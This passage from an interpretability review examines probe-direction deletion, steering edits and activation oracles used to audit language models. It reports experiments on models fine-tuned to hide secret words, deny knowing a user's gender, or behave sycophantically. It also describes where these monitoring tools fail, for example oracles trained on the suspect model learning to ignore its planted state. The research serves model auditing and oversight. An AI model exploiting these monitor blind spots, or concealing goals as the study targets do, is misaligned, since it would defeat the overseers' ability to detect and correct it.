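Many researchers delete only the first probe's direction. If $\hat w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is $h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\hat w$. They take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and a small loss as evidence that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually remains in the edited activation. He tested this on small four-layer models of five architectures, each trained to track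 a changing quantity, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. After he deleted a probe's direction, a newly trained probe was within two percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

The one-hot digits show how this can happen. The original carry probe weights each digit by its value, from 0 to 9. Subtracting $6\tfrac{1}{3}$ from every weight gives a new probe whose weights are perpendicular to the old ones, so deleting the old direction does not change its scores. Every prompt has exactly two entries equal to 1, so the subtraction lowers all the scores by the same amount, and a new threshold corrects for this. After the deletion, the new probe still predicts the carry for all 100 pairs.

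Jiang found that removing a property completely could reverse the conclusion about whether a model needs it. On two of his three tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when he deleted one direction, which would normally suggest that they did not need the property. When he removed directions iteratively, they lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. They lost less than 4% when he removed random subspaces of the same size.

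The random comparison is essential when the procedure deletes many directions. On his third task, counting nested brackets, the procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. The transformer lost 93% of its accuracy above chance, but it also lost 59% after a random removal of the same size. When only 32 directions were removed, the difference was much clearer, at 83% against 4%.

Even the iterative procedure often stopped before the property was gone. In one network that kept track of odd and even, a newly trained probe still scored 86% after 100 deletions. By Jiang's argument, such a case does not fully test whether the model needs the property. The procedure also targets only linear probes, so a nonlinear trace may remain after they all fail. In one training run, however, a new probe scored only 51.4% after 23 directions were deleted, where chance is 50%, and the model solved the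 task as well as before. The model therefore did not need the property in linear form at that layer, even though it had been decodable there.

A drop in accuracy after a successful removal still does not show that the model held the candidate state. Removing every linear trace of the carry from the one-hot layer requires deleting whatever separates large digits from small ones. The model would then add badly even though the layer never contained a carry bit. Checking the input-digit features would reveal this problem, as it does when the researcher shifts the activation.

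### Flexible maps

The carry test assumes the state lies along a single direction. Real models may store it in a more complicated way, so a researcher might train a nonlinear map that converts each activation into a carry bit and a remainder, flips the bit, and converts the result back. Sutter and colleagues (2025) object that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm.

In the adding model, for example, a sufficiently flexible map could learn to turn the activation for 47 + 25 into one that the later layers treat as 41 + 21. The model would then print 62, as if the researcher had removed the carry. The same method would work for most other sums, so the map could score well on outputs even if the model had no carry bit. This resembles a flexible probe computing the answer itself, except that the map computes a suitable replacement for the prompt.

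The prediction about the input digits would fail in this case, because features for numbers ending in 1 would replace those for numbers ending in 7 and 5. This test works only if the researcher has defined the features independently and kept their measurements simple. If the map can also redefine the features, the substitution can go undetected. A map should therefore have the same controls as a probe: a limit on its capacity, testing on prompts it wasn't trained on, and a comparison with a map trained on a copy of the target with random weights.

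### States that no prompt produces

An edit may also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a version of this for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. Their proof builds on the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. A model with a limited context has a finite number of possible prompts, so those prompts produce only a finite set of points in a continuous activation space. Adding a steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. The proof covers random vectors and differences between the average activations of two sets of prompts, a common way to find a direction such as $d$. Even if someone chose a vector that matched a natural activation at one token, the match would almost surely fail at the next.

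Mishra and colleagues conclude that a behaviour produced by steering need not be one that a user could produce with a prompt. The theorem is only a limited problem for testing a decoder. It concerns exact matches, so it would apply equally to an edit in the tenth decimal place and to one that breaks the model, and it does not measure how abnormal an edited activation is. The test also introduces some abnormality on purpose. The prompt determines the carry, so no prompt containing 47 + 25 can have a correct carry bit of 0.

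An abnormal activation may affect the output in an abnormal way. Jiang cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that an edit can change the output as if a feature had changed, while acting through a pathway that is normally dormant. Checking intermediate features can help detect this. If the answer changes to 62 but the features for the tens digit do not change as predicted, the edit probably acted through a different pathway.

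Keeping the edit small also helps. The shift from $m_1$ to $m_0$ moves the activation only as far as the usual difference between prompts with and without a carry. Ameisen and colleagues' edits to the addition features were much stronger. Their transcoder's features are never negative in an ordinary run, so reversing the sign of an active feature gives it a value it never has naturally. Such edits are useful for finding which features are connected, but the size of the response may differ from that in an ordinary run.

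## The tests applied to activation oracles

Several research groups have tested activation oracles, so they make a useful case for working through these steps. The first step, choosing the decoder's capacity, leaves little to adjust. An oracle is a copy of the target model with some extra trainable weights, so it has far more capacity than any probe, and what it does with activations depends mainly on its training. Karvonen and colleagues used about one million examples:

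| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The text just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | A yes-or-no answer about a text, such as whether a review is positive |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | An answer about the instructions that the target had received |

All the activations came from the original models, before any fine-tuning. Half of the context-prediction examples asked for the earlier text, so about 300,000 examples rewarded text inversion directly. In the other two tasks, the right answer usually follows from text that the target has read. Text inversion solves many of the classification questions when the oracle receives the whole sequence, so Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit it by supplying a single activation in two thirds of those examples.

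As in the digits example, training an oracle on correct answers does not clearly favour reading the target's conclusions over working out the answers from recovered text. It also penalises the oracle when it accurately reports the target's mistakes.

### Secrets that the prompt leaves out

The best evidence that oracles read something beyond the prompt comes from fine-tuned targets. In the Taboo task, Karvonen and colleagues gave 20 targets, each with its own secret word, prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" They then asked an oracle that had never trained on a fine-tuned model to name the word from the resulting activations. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best interpretability baseline, which used the logit lens. This method applies a model's output layer to an intermediate activation to find the words that activation makes most likely.

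Since all 20 targets received the same prompts, an oracle that relied only on the text could score at most 5%. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the same task with four oracles and reported accuracies from 17% to 65%. One of their oracles scored 41% on activations from a layer three quarters of the way through the target, but only 6% on activations from a layer halfway through.

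An oracle could name the secret word without reading a state that the target uses. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic biases its activations in ways that reveal the topic. To reduce this effect, the Taboo training data was 90% ordinary chat, but some trace of the word may remain.

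In a second task, each target had learned to treat every user as a man or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The third secret-keeping task is much weaker evidence. Each target received a hidden instruction in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. The target had learned to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best interpretability baseline. Karvonen and colleagues state that none of the three secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but base64 has no key, so anyone with the prompt can decode the instruction. The oracle could have recovered the encoded characters and decoded them itself. The natural baseline would be an ordinary copy of the target, given the prompt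 and asked to decode the instruction.

On one of the three tasks, the best method without activations beat the oracle. That method had the target model continue a user message that began with words such as "The secret is".

For their version of PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on 50,000 texts about 100 invented people with shuffled attributes. On the open-weight targets, an untrained copy of the model used as the verbalizer had an accuracy of about 5%, and a fully trained oracle had about 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%, but oracles with less varied training did about as well on that model.

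Inferring an attribute from the person's name should usually give the wrong answer on this dataset, so text inversion probably doesn't explain the gain. Guessing is harder to rule out, because some attribute values may be common and an answer counted as correct if it mentioned the right value anywhere. Many values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving the same value every time would usually score 3% to 5%, but it could score higher with a more common value. Running the same oracle on the original target, which never learned these facts, would show how much of the 14% comes from guessing.

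The target models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly, in which case even a perfect decoder would score poorly.

They also tried restricting the oracle's input. They fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice, then gave each model and its original a harmless request for a joke. The oracle received only the difference between the two models' activations at the first ten tokens. Another language model used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had changed. It scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the topic but not that the advice was bad. An existing method for interpreting activation differences did equally well, and methods that didn't use activations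 did only slightly worse.

### Wrong answers and confidence

The oracle's accuracy on Taboo was 21%. Karvonen and colleagues list its wrong answers as an important limitation, because they did not train their oracles to express uncertainty. They also warn that the results may not carry over to models with more realistic training, because their target models had unusually narrow fine-tuning.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of an oracle's confidence and found that the confidence the oracle itself stated gave no useful signal. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence both when it correctly named the secret word, "blue", and when it gave a wrong answer. For free-text answers, the best measure was how often the same answer came up in 20 attempts. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each word directly raised accuracy for all four oracles and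 more than doubled it for at least one.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar restriction to test whether a target believes that someone is evaluating it. The oracle must choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", and it answers with the options in both orders because an oracle may be more likely to pick whichever comes last.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues kept only the Taboo answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement helps filter out guesses, but it can't reveal a surrogate shortcut, because an oracle that recovers the prompt and reasons from it may give the same answer every time.

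### Answering without activations

On many ordinary questions, a method that reads only text does as well as an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to describe the film *Her* in detail and found three errors among its 14 claims. Their oracle flagged three claims as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen itself about its claims worked about as well. This is a single example, but because of it they dropped the task.

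In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested the public oracles for Qwen3 models more widely. About half of the oracles' answers to questions about the target's reasoning were too vague to check. One case study covered topics that Qwen censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle correctly reported that the target was withholding information, but an ordinary copy of Qwen given only the text of the conversation did about as well, and sometimes better.

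They then blanked the oracle's activation input, and it sometimes revealed more of the censored facts than it had with activations. Those facts must have come from the oracle's own weights, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. The test covered only three prompts, but it shows why a true statement from an oracle need not describe the target's activations.

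Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues tried a fairer text-only baseline, a copy with the same training as the oracle, and gave it all the context up to the point where the oracle's activations came from. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. They add that even if the result held on every task, oracles could still help to establish what a particular activation contains or to audit a different model, but would have no advantage as monitors. This result bears more directly on surrogate shortcuts than any other result on oracles, and it needs a careful repeat.

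### The same tokens in different contexts

Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks on which text inversion should not help, and found the oracles at or near chance on all three.

In one test, the oracle had to give the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written any of it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was. An oracle that received activations from the whole prompt could in principle have taken a shortcut by recovering the problem and calculating the answer itself, but this oracle neither did that nor read the answer from the target. The target may not have computed the answer by that point.

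Another task used 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was complete and the other lacked a detail needed to solve it, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases from the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations of each phrase from both versions. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle made the same judgement for both versions, and it never identified the missing detail. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

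This is a disagreement test in which the visible tokens stay the same while the context changes, and the oracle apparently responded to little except the tokens. The test fairly measures whether the oracle can read a state only if the target noticed that something was missing. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task, say the target did not notice. If they are right, there may have been no such state to read.

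In the third task, sycophancy, a user's stated preference had changed the target's answer, but the target's written reasoning never mentioned the user. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60. Bauer and colleagues dispute the conclusion that it performed near chance. In their version of the test, the original oracle was 50% accurate because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The bias toward "No" cannot explain the earlier 0.60, since AUROC does not depend on a fixed threshold. But the earlier test had only ten prompts of each kind, too few to distinguish 0.60 from either 0.50 or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.83 would still need to be compared with a text-only baseline, because sycophantic reasoning may be worded differently from ordinary reasoning.

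The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a target model abandons a line of reasoning, often after writing "Wait". In about 2,300 such moments in arithmetic problems, roughly 10% of the explanations were correct and specific. About 5% remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could explain from the preceding text.

To find out what the oracle was using, the researchers edited the reasoning that came before the "Wait". In one example, the target had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and they changed this to a check of the last digit. The tokens that supplied the activations stayed the same, and the oracle's explanation changed to fit the edit. But the words "units digit" appeared just before those tokens. Among the 15 edited examples, every correct change in the explanation repeated a keyword from the nearby text. The oracle was therefore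 using the activations, but probably to recover words from slightly earlier in the passage.

They also found narrower tasks on which the oracles had an advantage. On 15 multiple-choice questions about why the target had changed course, the oracle was right 66% of the time and a language model that saw only the words at that point was right 47% of the time, a difference of about three questions. The oracle was also much better than such a model at text inversion (reproducing the preceding tokens), the skill that its training rewarded most directly. It scored 45% on a measure of word overlap, against 19.5% for the language model.

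### Repairs to the training

Bauer and colleagues attributed these failures to the training recipe and tried to fix it. Their main change was to replace the system-prompt questions with questions written by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet split the target's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second, while the oracle received activations from the first part only. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This should make text inversion less useful, though that depends on how well Sonnet judges what can be inferred from a text.

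They also replaced web pages in the context-prediction task with on-policy text, which the target had written itself. Predicting the target's own next words might require more knowledge of what the target was about to do, since predicting how a web page continues requires little. Finally, they gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers and doubled the length of the vector added at each placeholder.

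AObench measures the effect with a set of tests that includes Taboo, sycophancy, missing information and backtracking. Scores are adjusted so that 0 is chance. The original recipe scored 0.244. Changing only the questions raised this to 0.310, and changing only the context-prediction text raised it to 0.274. Reading layer 22 of Qwen3-8B instead of layer 18 added 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together added 0.05. With all the changes, the score was 0.435.

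The benefit of reading several layers is uncertain. The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that reading several layers brought no substantial improvement in later evaluations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), by other researchers, extends the idea to every layer of the target, inserting each layer's activations at the corresponding layer of the oracle.

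The new oracles' combined score for avoiding false or irrelevant claims also rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and their adjusted score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Language models graded many of the answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that such grades are noisy. They describe the new oracles as marginally more capable and substantially more usable.

One AObench test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. The new oracles scored considerably higher on it. A high score shows that the oracle does more than name those tokens, but its answers could still differ because it recovers the different text that came before them, as probably happened in the edit experiment.

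The backtracking results are similarly ambiguous. The original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it was given the activation of the final token and 2.10 when it was given those of the last 50, which was higher than the score of an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread over many tokens. But text inversion also improves with more activations, and the ordinary Qwen was not trained on such questions. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles specifically for narrow tasks, and these consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

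### Oracles trained on the model they audit

In the secret-keeping tests, researchers trained the oracle on an original model and applied it to a copy that had since learned a secret. An auditor may not have a version of the model from before it learned the behaviour under investigation.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues used small models with either a planted preference for Italian food or a planted fixation on military submarines, and trained an oracle on one model of each kind. The oracle trained on the Italian-food model did poorly at detecting the preference for Italian food in other models, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle trained on an ordinary model. The oracle trained on the submarine model did poorly at detecting the submarine fixation instead.

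They propose a simple explanation. Suppose an activation is the sum of three parts:

$$h(x)=\mu+q(x)+\delta(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average activation, $q(x)$ comes from the preoccupation, and $\delta(x)$ is specific to the prompt. In the oracle's training, the correct answers concern the prompt, so they depend on $\delta(x)$. Both $\mu$ and $q(x)$ are present throughout the training data, but no answer mentions them, so the oracle learns to ignore them. An oracle trained on an ordinary model never learns to ignore $q(x)$ and can report it when it appears. On this account, the oracle is most likely to miss a state that is always present in its training data.

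Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the same weakness with secret words. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret and trained an oracle on each. The effect was clearest for targets that gave hints and had trained only on the word game:

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
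| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A target with a different secret word | 71% |
| A target with the same secret word | 35% |

A score of 35% is still well above guessing, but the oracle scored much lower when it was trained on the suspect model. For targets that refused to discuss the secret, all the oracles scored lower, and the differences between them were smaller.

Some of the activations behind the 94% average came from the target's own hints, and an oracle that recovered those hints might have guessed the word from them. But the average covers five kinds of prompt, including unrelated requests. If each kind counts equally, the oracle must have named the word in at least 70% of the unrelated cases. Fornasiere and colleagues, by contrast, found that no oracle could recover a word from unrelated prompts in Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo setting. The difference is probably due to training data.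 The targets in the table were trained without ordinary chat mixed in, so they may have carried a strong trace of the word in all their activations.

Bersia and Gaintseva also investigated where the failing oracles lost the word. A linear probe on the oracle's own later activations could still identify the word that the oracle did not say. The probe may have recognised the individual fine-tuned model instead of the word, because activations from the same models appeared in both its training and test data. In a more convincing experiment, they removed the oracle's trained changes from layers 18 to 23, and the probability of the correct word rose again. At least part of the failure therefore came from how the oracle turned what it had received into an answer.

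### Predicting the effects of an edit

A steering experiment by Jakkli and colleagues comes closest to the last step. They added a vector associated with pirates to the target's activations and gradually increased its strength. At a low strength, the oracle detected the change, although the target's text was almost unchanged and a language model that read the text detected nothing. The oracle could not have inferred the change from the prompt, which stayed the same. However, the experiment tested only whether the oracle could detect an added vector. It did not use the oracle's answer to predict changes in the target's later layers.

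*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that predictions of this kind would also help to check natural language autoencoders, because only a correct account of what a state does will predict the effect of altering it. Predicting behaviour is difficult, however. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a study in which researchers who had the target model's written reasoning were no better at predicting how its behaviour would change under different conditions when they also had activation-based tools.

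The Taboo models would suit a full test. A researcher could take a target whose secret word is "moon" and, keeping the prompt the same, shift its activations at one layer towards those of a target whose word is "leaf". If the oracle's answer changes to "leaf", features for leaves should become stronger in the next few layers and features for the moon weaker, while features for the user's request should not change. The researcher would have to measure the features in those layers because later ones also contain what the target learned about "moon" and may restore it.

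| Step | Evidence on activation oracles | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the decoder | Oracles are full copies of the target; training one on the secret-keeping model cut recovery from 94% to 35% | No random-label control or comparison of decoder sizes found |
| Predict without the state | Text alone did about as well on censored topics and in one test for factual errors; a trained text-only copy performed similarly in an early run | A careful repeat of the trained text-only baseline on every task |
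| Restrict and audit the input | Activation differences revealed the topic of fine-tuning; blanked activations did not stop the oracle from revealing censored facts | No systematic study of which tokens or layers the answers depend on |
| Test where prompt and state disagree | 21% on Taboo and 97% on user gender; about 14% on shuffled PersonaQA; the same judgement for 53 of 54 phrases in two contexts | PersonaQA on a target that never learned the facts; separate scores on the target's own mistakes |
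| Predict changes in intermediate features | An oracle detected a weak steering vector before the text visibly changed | No test of predicted feature changes found |
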